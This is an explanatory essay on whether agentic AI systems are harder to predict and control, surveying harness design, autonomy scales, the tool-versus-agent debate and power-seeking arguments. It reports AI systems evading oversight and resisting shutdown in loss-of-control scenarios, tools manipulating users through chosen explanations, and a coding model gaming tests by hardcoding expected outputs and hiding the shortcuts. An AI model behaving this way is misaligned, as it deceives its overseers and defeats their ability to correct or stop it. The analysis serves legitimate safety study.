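# Are Agentic AI Systems Harder to Predict and Control than Non-Agentic Ones?

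## What makes an AI system agentic

An agentic AI system, or agent, pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with limited human direction at each step. A non-agentic system returns an output, such as an answer, a translation or a forecast, and leaves any action to a person or other software. The chatbots that became popular in 2022 and 2023 were mostly non-agentic. Companies have since built the same sort of model into agents that write software, browse the web and send email. Researchers disagree about whether agents are harder to predict and control than non-agentic systems, and about what would make them so.

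Predictability is how well an observer can say in advance what steps a system will take or what result it will produce. Controllability is how far people can direct, correct and stop a system, and undo what it has done.

The answer matters for the most severe risks that people attribute to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems escape everyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think they could end in human extinction. In these scenarios a system carries out long plans, evades oversight and blocks attempts to stop it, so it has to be an agent. A system that only answers questions could contribute only through the people who act on its answers. On evidence from before December 2025, the experts judged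 that agents could not yet operate alone for long enough to cause a loss of control. They also reported that the length of task agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so that judgement may soon be outdated.

Ordinary mistakes are also more harmful when an agent makes them, because people have fewer chances to step in first. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of a user outside Japan who tells an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. A chatbot that made the same mistake would only have recommended the ticket, and the user would have ignored it.

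*When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the international report, as warning, "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight." Taken literally, this is close to true by definition, since autonomy means acting without someone directing each step. It leaves open whether agents are harder to predict and control for other reasons, and whether people could restore the missing oversight with reasonable effort.

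### From text generator to agent

A language model takes text as input and produces text as output, so it cannot open a file or send a message by itself. To let it act, engineers describe a set of commands in its input, along with the format for invoking them. When the model's output contains a request in that format, known as a tool call, software called the harness carries it out. The harness also gives the model its instructions and memory and runs it repeatedly.

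*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks for a diagram in a project's documentation. The harness assembles a prompt from the request, some standing instructions, a list of tools and a description of the working folder, and sends it to the model. The model returns a tool call to read the existing document. The harness runs that command, appends the document's contents to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The model might then return a command to edit the file. The cycle continues until the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call, such as a note that the diagram is in place. Control then returns to the user. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. If the prompt grows too long for the model to process, the harness replaces it with a shorter version and continues.

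The loop is the most important part of this arrangement. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, lists four things that a harness must have: a loop, tools, a way to manage what enters the model's input, and at least one check that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. Without the loop, he writes, the system "answers once and stops". *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single model call as the limiting case of an agent, one allowed only one call and no outside actions. On either account, a chatbot and an agent can contain the same model and differ only in the surrounding software.

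In practice, the model and its harness are becoming harder to separate. According to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), developers now train leading models inside particular harnesses, so the harness "is not a neutral wrapper". A model trained in one harness may behave differently in another.

### Agency by degrees

Attempts to draw a sharp line around agents have tended to catch too much. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook counts as an agent anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which lets in a thermostat. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, set that definition beside six others from computer science and, like most recent writers, chose to grade agency instead of drawing a line. Four dimensions matter most for prediction and control:

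- complexity of the goal: how many steps, subgoals and trade-offs the task involves;
- range of actions: what the system can change, and how much those changes matter;
- autonomy: how far the system proceeds without human direction or approval;
- length of operation: how long it keeps going before it stops or hands back control.

Shavit and colleagues use a similar list. They define a system's "agenticness" as the degree to which it can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision", and they split this into goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. They include long time horizons in environmental complexity, whereas *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) treats coherence over time as a separate dimension.

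Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank AI systems on a single five-level scale by how much of the program's course the model determines. At the first level, the program only prints the model's output. At the second, the output selects between two paths that a programmer wrote. At the third, the model picks a function and its inputs. At the fourth, the model also determines whether the program continues and what it does next, though people still decide which functions exist. At the fifth, the system writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk to people grows with each level and that nobody should build systems at the fifth.

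The two schemes can disagree about the same system. A much better model in the same harness will handle harder goals with less help, so the system scores higher on Shavit and colleagues' measure but stays on the same rung of Mitchell and colleagues' ladder. A weak model run in a loop reaches the fourth rung even if it fails at nearly everything it tries. The ladder also ignores what the system's actions affect. A coding agent that writes and runs programs inside a sealed test machine is on the top rung, one above an agent that can only choose from a fixed menu of bank transfers, although most people would rather leave the coding agent unattended.

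Neither scheme is quite suited to testing agency. Shavit and colleagues say that agenticness is conceptually distinct from performance, but their definition includes how difficult a goal the system can achieve and how reliably, which are both aspects of performance. The ladder avoids this problem but reduces several differences to one number.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a choice developers make rather than an automatic result of capability. The paper describes one agent at five levels of autonomy, keeping the model, tools, computer and request (a study of generative AI's economic impact in the United States) the same. The levels correspond to the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. At the first level, the user plans the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports. By the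 third, the agent draws up and executes the plan, and the user comments on it. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from the power to act. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has a lot of autonomy and little power, while an agent that has many tools but stops to ask for feedback has a lot of power and little autonomy.

### Five systems compared

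The grades below are rough judgements about typical versions of five systems, and a different product would shift some of them.

| System | Complexity of goal | Range of actions | Autonomy | Length of operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Very low: hold one temperature | Very narrow: heating on or off | Very high: nobody approves a switch | Years |
| Route planner | Moderate: best path through a large network | None: it displays a route | Low: the driver makes every turn | Seconds |
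| Chatbot | High: almost any question | None beyond its text | Low: the user reads, then decides | Seconds to minutes |
| Chatbot that can send email | High | Moderate: messages to anyone, hard to take back | Low or high, depending on whether the user confirms each message | Minutes |
| Coding agent left running for hours | Very high: many dependent subgoals | Wide: edits files, runs commands, installs software | High | Hours |

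No single ranking fits all four columns. The coding agent ranks highest on goals and actions, but the thermostat operates for longer and is at least as autonomous. The thermostat also has a wider range of actions than the route planner and the plain chatbot, because it changes the temperature of a room, but its goal is the least complex. The route planner, which Holden Karnofsky used as a model for his proposal to build advanced AI as tools, performs a fairly hard computation but does not act on the result.

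When Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded real systems, the ranking also changed from one property to another. They gave AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, the same autonomy grade as Claude 3.5 Sonnet equipped with tools, but a far lower grade for its effect on the world, because AlphaGo can only affect a game. Waymo's driverless car scored above ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy, effect and goal complexity, but below it on generality.

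The thermostat is the most instructive of the five cases because it runs for years without supervision, yet nobody finds it hard to predict or switch off. Autonomy and long operation are therefore not enough to make a system hard to predict or control. If agents are harder to manage, the difficulty must come from autonomy combined with something else in the table, such as goals that can be reached in many ways or actions that people cannot easily reverse.

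The two chatbots differ only by one added tool. The model can be the same in both, but with the tool, a mistaken sentence that would have stayed on the user's screen can reach a customer. Having more tools does not necessarily give a system better judgement about when to use them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that send email, manage files and run commands on a computer, but places them only at level 2 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. Level 3 requires a system to recognise when a task exceeds its competence and hand it over to a person, which these agents could not reliably do.

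Some agents run for hours, but this has not been typical. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, its coding agent, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026. These running times are easy to confuse with a better-known estimate by the research organisation METR, which found that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. METR's estimate measures how difficult the tasks are, and the model may finish them much faster than a person would.

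### Separating agency from capability and access

A recent agent differs from an older chatbot in several ways at once. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, observe that people call a system "more agentic" when it has a stronger model, a richer harness, a longer task or access to a more consequential environment. None of these implies the others. For example, a company can give a weak model its passwords, or give a strong one no authority to act. If the agent does more damage than the chatbot, the comparison alone cannot show which difference was responsible.

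Which of these properties causes the danger may not matter much to someone deciding whether to install a particular product, because they come bundled together. It matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to restrict. If the danger comes from access, narrower permissions would remove most of it without removing the loop. If it comes from capability, a very capable chatbot deserves as much worry as an agent. There is a case against agents as such only if the loop and the lack of supervision cause harm of their own.

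According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure how well an agent performs rather than how independently it acts. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) recommends that organisations grade what an agent can do separately from what they allow it to do, using the first to inform the second but not to determine it. There is some evidence that, in practice, what agents are allowed to do does not depend only on what they can do. Anthropic found that its longest runs lengthened smoothly across several model releases, whereas they should have jumped at each release if capability were the only cause. Growing user trust and product improvements are more likely explanations, though the company could not isolate their effects.

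*ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office agents in simulated workspaces, likewise gives no support for using capability as a stand-in for risk. The Opus model completed the most tasks, 63 percent, and tied for the highest rate of unsafe actions, 23 percent. GPT-5.4 completed 53 percent and had the lowest unsafe rate, 7 percent. But the much weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also had an unsafe rate of 23 percent, which rose to 33 percent in a different harness. None of the pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is only suggestive.

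A fair test holds the model, task, tools and permissions fixed and changes only how the system proceeds. For instance, it could compare a system in which a person reviews each command before it runs with one in which the harness runs each command immediately. To study the effect of being able to act, a researcher can instead remove the tools and keep everything else fixed, as *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) does in its paired design.

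Factors unrelated to agency can distort even careful comparisons. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then inside three kinds of harness, producing 60,112 scored answers. Two of the harnesses made almost no difference on average. The third, which splits a question into parts and passes them to separate copies of the model, lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points because the splitting step usually dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions, leaving the copies to respond to a different kind of question. Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items moved scores by about 5 to 20 points even without splitting. The benchmarks also consisted of questions on topics such as bias and truthfulness, which gave the models little opportunity to take consequential actions. The near-zero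 average effects of the first two harnesses are therefore good evidence that a harness need not change a model's answers, but weak evidence about what happens when the model can act.

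## The proposal to build tools instead of agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a way to get most of the benefit of very capable AI without letting it act. His essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, explained why GiveWell did not recommend donating to that organisation, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute hoped to build an AI far more capable than any human and make it safe by giving it goals that matched what people want. Karnofsky put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 percent, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, because nobody could test the theory before switching the system on.

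Karnofsky modelled his alternative on Google Maps. The software scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. Karnofsky called this kind of software a tool, and LessWrong, the forum where he published the essay, credits him with coining the term "tool AI".

Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would score highest on some criterion, given a fixed set of data. A tool then displays that action, along with its likely consequences and other high-scoring options, while an agent carries it out. Programmers can build either one if they can separate the calculation from what follows, and Karnofsky thought that they could in nearly all existing software. For example, IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*,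 but it could just as easily have listed its candidate answers with a score beside each.

Karnofsky did not rule out building agents. He expected a very capable tool to help researchers work out how to build a safe agent, and to let them test a proposed goal before giving it to a system that could act.

### The safety argument

Karnofsky did not number the steps of his argument, but it depends on four premises:

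1. A person sees the plan before anything happens.
2. The person can judge whether the plan is good.
3. The person can decline it.
4. The system has no stake in which plan the person chooses.

If all four premises hold, a bad plan does harm only when a person carries it out after a fair chance to spot the problem. A route planner easily meets them because the driver can see the whole route, understands what a road is and can turn off it at any time, and the program has no goal that a detour would serve. Karnofsky's critics doubted that the premises would still hold for a system much more capable than the people using it.

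### Seeing the plan before anything happens

Calculating a route is harmless, but Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, doubted that a far more powerful system's calculations would be. In the phone call and emails that make up Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), he worried that such a system might take over computing hardware to work out or check its answer, causing damage before it had any plan to display. In his extreme example, it converts the whole planet into computers.

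Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, explained in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* why the calculation might need to be so powerful. No planner can check every possible action, so it needs shortcuts, and good shortcuts are hard to find. Researchers took about 30 years to establish that 20 moves are always enough to solve a Rubik's Cube, and they had to invent new methods and run them on a cluster of computers. A system that outdid humanity at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code. A tool runs the same search as an agent, so if that search is dangerous, the tool is too. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, likewise warned that a powerful search inside a tool could find harmful solutions or develop unplanned agent-like behaviour.

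Karnofsky's answer was to keep the data fixed. If more data would help, the tool would recommend collecting it, and a person would decide whether to do so. This would prevent a system from gathering information on its own, but not from writing and running programs as part of its reasoning. To contain those programs, developers would need to isolate the computer from the outside world. That is easier with a tool, which only needs a screen, than with an agent that has to contact an airline to book flights. But the protection would come from the isolation, and a developer could skip it and still call the product a tool.

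### Judging the plan

Yudkowsky argued that people might see an entire plan and still have no idea whether it was good. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason for the move would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. A more advanced system might propose a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein would cure cancer. Nobody could confirm that the protein would fold as predicted just by reading the sequence.

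Stuart Armstrong, another AI risk researcher, thought that nearly everything would depend on the summary. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) argued that a plan to prevent human suffering would consist of steps such as funding a certain laboratory, emailing a certain politician and typing a certain series of commands, rather than a plain instruction to "kill all humans" or "cure all diseases". The user would have to rely on the tool's account of where these steps led. People could not improve the summaries by comparing several and picking the best, because they would not know what each one was summarising. They could practise on simple problems and make spot checks, which Armstrong considered useful but weak.

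Even an honest summary can leave out the detail that matters. Grace (2014) observed in *Superintelligence 15*, from a reading guide to Bostrom's book, that any preview of the future has to omit almost everything. To give a useful warning, the system must identify details that might bother the user while remaining uncertain whether they would. If it is wrong about what the user values, nothing would prompt it to mention the detail that would make the user refuse.

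These objections are strongest for plans that people can try only once. A biologist cannot recognise a cure in a DNA sequence, but she can make the protein and test it on cells before anyone gives it to a patient. A chess player who cannot follow an engine's reasoning can check how often its advice wins. Neither method works for a plan to reorganise a country's economy. But an agent's plan would be just as hard to judge, and the agent would carry it out without waiting for anyone to judge it. The difficulty of judging plans therefore reduces the advantage of tools over agents without making agents safer.

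### Declining the plan

A person can decline a tool's advice only if it isn't carried out automatically. Tallinn pointed out that anyone could automate this by writing a trivial "master program" that repeatedly asked the system for the best next step and carried it out. He imagined one that asked what data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless someone connects the two, which he considered neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person.

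Developers have since found it both easy and tempting to turn tools into agents. The harness that runs a coding agent such as Codex in a loop is a master program in Tallinn's sense. Competition also pushes developers towards agents, as Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The time needed for human approval is another reason to build them. Grace noted that a daily check-in would be a small burden, but that a system would become very slow if a person had to understand and approve every decision about how it used its internal resources.

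Armstrong raised a subtler problem. Suppose a plan begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. People would stop following it after the first murder or two, so a tool that predicted this would give the plan a low score for failing to achieve its goal. High scores would go to plans that people would not want to stop, or would not want to stop until it was too late. Some of those plans would be good, but the search would also favour any harmful plan that stayed attractive for long enough, which would make people's freedom to decline a plan less useful.

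### Having no stake in the choice

Karnofsky argued that Google Maps has no reason to trick its users, because it is not trying to maximise anything through them. It scores routes and displays the result. He considered it a category error to say that such a program "wants" something. A tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone on purpose.

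Yudkowsky objected that this took the explanation for granted. Whoever writes the part of the program that explains the plan must specify what makes one explanation better than another. In an example he borrowed from a LessWrong commenter, the criterion is accuracy. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide. The disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing and the prediction was correct. If the criterion is instead the quality of the final result, a false explanation can score well by leading the user to a good result. If it is the user's happiness, the system may do best by persuading the user to take drugs.

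Whether Karnofsky's premise holds depends on what the program maximises. Let *f*(*a*) be the predicted outcome if someone carries out action *a*, and let *P* score outcomes. Karnofsky's tool finds and displays

*a\** = the action *a* for which *P*(*f*(*a*)) is highest.

Now let *g*(*m*) be the predicted outcome if the user reads message *m*. The program that Yudkowsky feared finds and displays

*m\** = the message *m* for which *P*(*g*(*m*)) is highest.

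Being persuasive does not raise a plan's score under the first formula, because the score already assumes that someone carries out the plan. An effective plan can therefore rank first even if it sounds repellent. Under the second formula, the program chooses its words for their effect on the reader, which makes it an agent whose only action is to display text. The premise is therefore true only of the first program. Yudkowsky still has a point about that program, since someone must decide how to explain *a\** to a person who cannot understand it unaided.

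The first program can have its own bias. Armstrong noted that the AI itself is one of the most powerful resources available to the user. Plans that keep the user coming back for advice, or that turn the tool into an agent, may therefore score well even though the tool has no preferences. He concluded that a tool was only slightly safer than an agent.

Developers train a language model rather than writing either formula into it. If the training rewards answers that people rate highly, the model may learn to produce whatever wins approval, which is closer to the second formula. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, sometimes passed coding tests by returning the expected values without solving the problem. Users reported that it hid these shortcuts in other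 files. Neither Anthropic nor the users wanted this. Karnofsky expected a tool to behave "as its instructions say", and the case shows that a trained model may not. It is not direct evidence about systems that only answer questions, because the model was working as a coding agent.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Armstrong preferred what he called an oracle to a tool, although both only give answers. Bostrom's classification, which Grace summarises, makes the difference clearer by separating what a system can do from whether it has goals.

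| Type | What it does | Does it pursue goals? | When does a person decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions and does nothing else | It may | After each answer |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for another | Yes | Before each command |
| Sovereign | Acts on its own, possibly towards long-range objectives | Yes | Seldom, once it is running |
| Tool | Produces results for someone to use | No | Usually at every step |

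An oracle may be an agent that people have confined to answering questions. Karnofsky complained that the Singularity Institute always pictured question-answering AI this way, as something dangerous in a box, when he meant a system with no goals. A program that chooses its messages for their effect would be this dangerous kind of oracle. Taking away a system's ability to act does not remove its goals, so a safety case for tools must show both that the system cannot act and that it isn't trying to achieve anything through its answers.

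Bostrom thought the types differed little in what they could ultimately do, since people could use any of them to do roughly what the others do. A good oracle could supply the design for a genie. A genie or a sovereign could describe what it was about to do, which would give people much of the preview Karnofsky wanted from a tool. Bostrom considered a genie more dangerous than an oracle, and anyone planning to lock a genie away from the world might do better to ask an oracle for blueprints. But he did not think it was obvious how to rank all the types by safety, partly because the safety of an oracle or a genie depends on who gives the instructions. A sovereign with good goals might do less harm than an obedient genie with a cruel owner.

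Bostrom also suggested that an agent may be preferable in some cases, because an "explicitly agent-like structure" could make a superintelligence more predictable and transparent. If designers store a system's goals in one known place, they can read them and work out roughly what it will aim for. A goal that emerges by accident inside a tool is harder to find. This argument applies only to agents designed this way, and current agents are not. A language-model agent gets its instructions from a prompt that anyone can read, but its other tendencies come from training and are not stored in a separate place where people can look them up.

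### Agency in the argument about power-seeking

Joseph Carlsmith's work shows most precisely why agency matters to the worst predictions about AI. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered systems with three properties:

- advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, engineering, military strategy or persuasion;
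- agentic planning: they make plans to reach objectives, using a model of the world, and carry those plans out;
- strategic awareness: their model of the world is accurate about what they could do by gaining power over people, and by keeping it.

He argued that such systems will probably become feasible in the coming decades and that people will have strong incentives to build them. It may then be harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look good enough to use. If some of the systems in use seek power in this way and their efforts add up, humans could permanently lose control of their future.

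*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) quotes Carlsmith's reasoning that "power is extremely useful to accomplishing objectives". A system with a harmful objective would therefore usually have some reason to acquire power and, by the same logic, to avoid being switched off. In this argument, the motive comes from agency, because a system without an objective would have no use for power.

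The other two properties are just as necessary. AlphaGo plans and plays Go better than any human, but its model of the world contains only a board, so it cannot plan to gain power outside the game. A weak agent might understand how power works and still fail to gain any. Karnofsky's tool would have the capability and perhaps the awareness, but it falls outside Carlsmith's definition because it would make plans without carrying them out. If someone connected it to Tallinn's master program, the combined system would have all three properties.

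Having all three properties does not guarantee that a system will seek power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges two mathematical results offered in support of the argument, one by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares and one by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Carlsmith's own statement applies only when other things are equal, and they might not be if a system has a modest objective that extra power would barely help, or faces a high risk of being caught. Agency is better understood as necessary for this kind of catastrophe than as sufficient for it.

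### Risks that remain without agency

Karnofsky told Tallinn that a tool capable enough to count as general AI would be "enormously dangerous", because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take control of the world than about someone connecting it to a program with a foolish goal. None of the four premises rules out such a takeover, because the person would see the plan, understand it, approve of it and carry it out, and the harm would fall on everyone else.

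Mistaken reliance is less dramatic and probably more common. A tool can answer the wrong question or score the options badly, and a busy user may accept the first suggestion without reading the rest. Yudkowsky imagined a user who had already taken a dozen answers on faith. If those answers had all worked out, checking the thirteenth might seem like a waste of time. The premises are that a person can judge the plan and decline it, but neither ability helps a user who has stopped checking.

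Building a tool instead of an agent does little to stop a determined wrongdoer who is willing to carry out the steps, though it may slow them down. It does more to protect someone relying on a mistaken answer, because it gives them time to notice the mistake. For example, a chatbot would only have recommended the plane ticket to Japan, so the user could have caught the error before buying it.

### Who holds which view

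Karnofsky later became less confident in the proposal. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, 2016), he wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its behaviour, might make an effective agent easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He had expected that people could inspect a tool's reasoning, but he now thought that reinforcement learning and deep learning made it extremely hard to see how a system reached its conclusions. He had also noticed that AI researchers who disagreed with Bostrom's book did not appeal to the distinction between tools and agents. He still saw some potential in tools, but a greater risk than before that they would prove infeasible.

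Yudkowsky's position has become firmer. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that developers cannot make an AI docile just by wanting it to be, that training for harder tasks tends to produce more agent-like behaviour, and that companies are deliberately building agents because customers want them. On the other side, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) urges people to "close the gates" to AGI (AI with broadly human-level abilities) and superintelligence and to build something else instead. Eric Drexler's AI services and Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI are more detailed proposals for getting advanced capabilities without a single powerful agent.

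Field (2025) surveyed a wider group of experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and reported that they cluster into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. Participants rated how far they agreed with nine statements, read a short article and rated the statements again.

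Before reading an article, 37 percent of participants agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, and 35 percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Fifty-one percent agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. Participants who expected AIs to be tools also tended to think that others overstate catastrophic risks. Reading the article had little effect on participants' answers.

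The two camps are less distinct than their names make them sound. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. About 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to 120 percent, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both.

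The differences between professions are even less reliable. On a five-point scale, safety researchers averaged 1.29 for the statement about turning AIs off, against 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for people in industry. The published averages are consistent with samples of only about seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the study. The response rate was about 10 percent, and people who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply.

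Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) well or fairly well, 15 percent (only three or four people) thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Reading about safety might change minds, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. Field also overstates the unfamiliarity in the abstract, writing that only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals. That figure is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well.

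The survey also asked what future AIs *will* be like, whereas Karnofsky was arguing about what people *should* build. Someone can agree with him and still answer that future AIs will not be tools, because they expect companies to deploy agents widely anyway.

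## AI pictured as a built structure and as a process of change

Some people compare AI to a built object, such as a bridge or a hammer, which an engineer can inspect before anyone relies on it. Others compare it to something that changes over time, such as a growing plant, which people can watch and try to steer. These comparisons affect which safeguards seem sensible. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023) lists 55 analogies for AI and what each one draws policymakers' attention to. For example, calling AI a product draws attention to procurement and product-safety rules, while calling it a complex adaptive system draws attention to unpredictability, critical thresholds and accidents caused by a system's normal operation.

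Maas thinks a metaphor can be more or less suitable for a purpose, but not wrong. He cites a 2011 study in which people who read about crime described as a "beast" recommended law-and-order policies, while people who read about it as a "virus" put more weight on public-health measures. The effect was limited, since most people in the second group still preferred law and order.

### Made things and growing things

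*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a post by a safety researcher who used to work at an engineering firm, contrasts a bridge with an AI that founds and runs a company. A bridge designer knows exactly what the bridge has to do, which is to stay up and sway no more than a set amount under a given load and wind. Nobody could write down what the AI should be doing on a given day, and much of its value would come from doing things nobody had thought of. In 1994, Jeff Bezos could not have specified Amazon's cloud-computing business, because that kind of business did not exist yet.

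In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, imagines a hammer coming off a production line and saying that it is a hammer. He considers AI "more akin to something grown than something made". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares developing a model to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, where people set the conditions but do not design the internal mechanisms. Anthropic describes the document that sets out Claude's intended character as "less like a cage and more like a trellis", an image that combines a built structure with growth.

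These growth metaphors all describe how a model is created, so they apply equally to a chatbot and to an agent that contains the same model. They cannot explain why the agent would be harder to predict, but they do explain why both are hard to inspect. As *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) observes, developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of defining them beforehand.

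Comparisons to fire and rivers are no more helpful, because neither describes a running AI system. Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie called their book on AI *The New Fire*. According to the IET's *Book review The New Fire by Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie*, they wanted to replace the usual comparison of AI to electricity, which people have tamed. But in Bocconi University's *Humans lead AI triad*, Imbrie explains that AI resembles fire because it can do good or harm depending on how humans use it, which is a point about users. Mechanize's *The future of AI is already written* compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, to argue that people cannot choose which technologies they end up with.

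Minai (2025) argues in *Bounded Alignment* that an agent with general intelligence and its environment are both complex dynamical systems, whose states change over time in ways that depend on their current state. The agent's behaviour emerges from its interactions with the environment and changes that environment, which then affects what the agent does next. Minai concludes that nobody could anticipate every situation such an agent would meet. He also expects it to keep learning, so experience could erase any "factory settings" for good behaviour. In his view, people can at best hope for behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone, which is roughly what they expect of other people and trained animals.

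Minai's position paper is about future systems and reports no experiments. But his central claim, that agent and environment keep changing each other, also holds for the agents companies sell now, and it can be made exact without deciding whether an agent really has goals or beliefs. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, regard the word "agent" as a misleading metaphor for what is only a mathematical transformation of data. Even if they are right, it matters whether software applies that transformation once or hundreds of times.

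### The closed loop

A system that gives a single answer computes a function:

output = *f*(input)

Here *f* stands for the trained model. A tester can try many inputs and look at the outputs. The results are a good guide to real use as long as the real inputs are similar to the tested ones.

An agent applies *f* repeatedly in a closed loop, where its outputs change the world and the changed world supplies its next input. At step *t*:

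*a*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ)

(*s*ₜ₊₁, *o*ₜ₊₁) = *E*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The action *a* depends on the history *h*, which contains the original request and every action and observation so far. The environment *E* maps the current state of the world, *s*, and the action to a new state and a new observation, *o*. The harness then adds *a* and *o* to the history. The full sequence of observations and actions is the agent's trajectory.

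Most language models also involve chance, because the model assigns a probability to each possible output and the software draws one. Making Science Public's *Stochastic flock* (2026), a blog post about a new metaphor for groups of AI agents, likens this sort of process to ludo rather than chess.

Understanding *f* perfectly is not enough to know the trajectory, which also depends on *E*. For example, when a coding agent adds a diagram to a document, its actions after reading the document depend on the contents. If a colleague has rewritten the document, the same model may act differently on the same request. Inspecting the model would not reveal the rewrite, because the change is in the file. Other environments contain websites, customers and other agents that may react to what the agent does.

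A tester can work around this by copying the environment and running the whole loop many times. The results describe *f* and *E* together, so they are only as reliable as the copy of the environment. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, also in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that no copy can be good enough for superintelligence. Developers would have to align the system before it could kill them, then rely on that alignment in conditions they had never been able to test.

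Even someone who knows both *f* and *E* may be unable to predict far ahead. For example, one rule doubles a number at each step and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. If a forecaster's starting number is off by one millionth, the error doubles at each step, and after 20 steps it is larger than the whole range of possible values, so the forecast is worthless. If the rule halves the number instead, the same error shrinks to about one trillionth over the same 20 steps.

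Both rules run in a loop, but only the first is hard to predict. Predictability depends on whether small differences grow or shrink from one step to the next. A closed loop that shrinks them can make a system more predictable. For example, when a room gets too warm, a thermostat switches the heating off and the temperature falls back, so the owner can predict the temperature without predicting when the heating will run.

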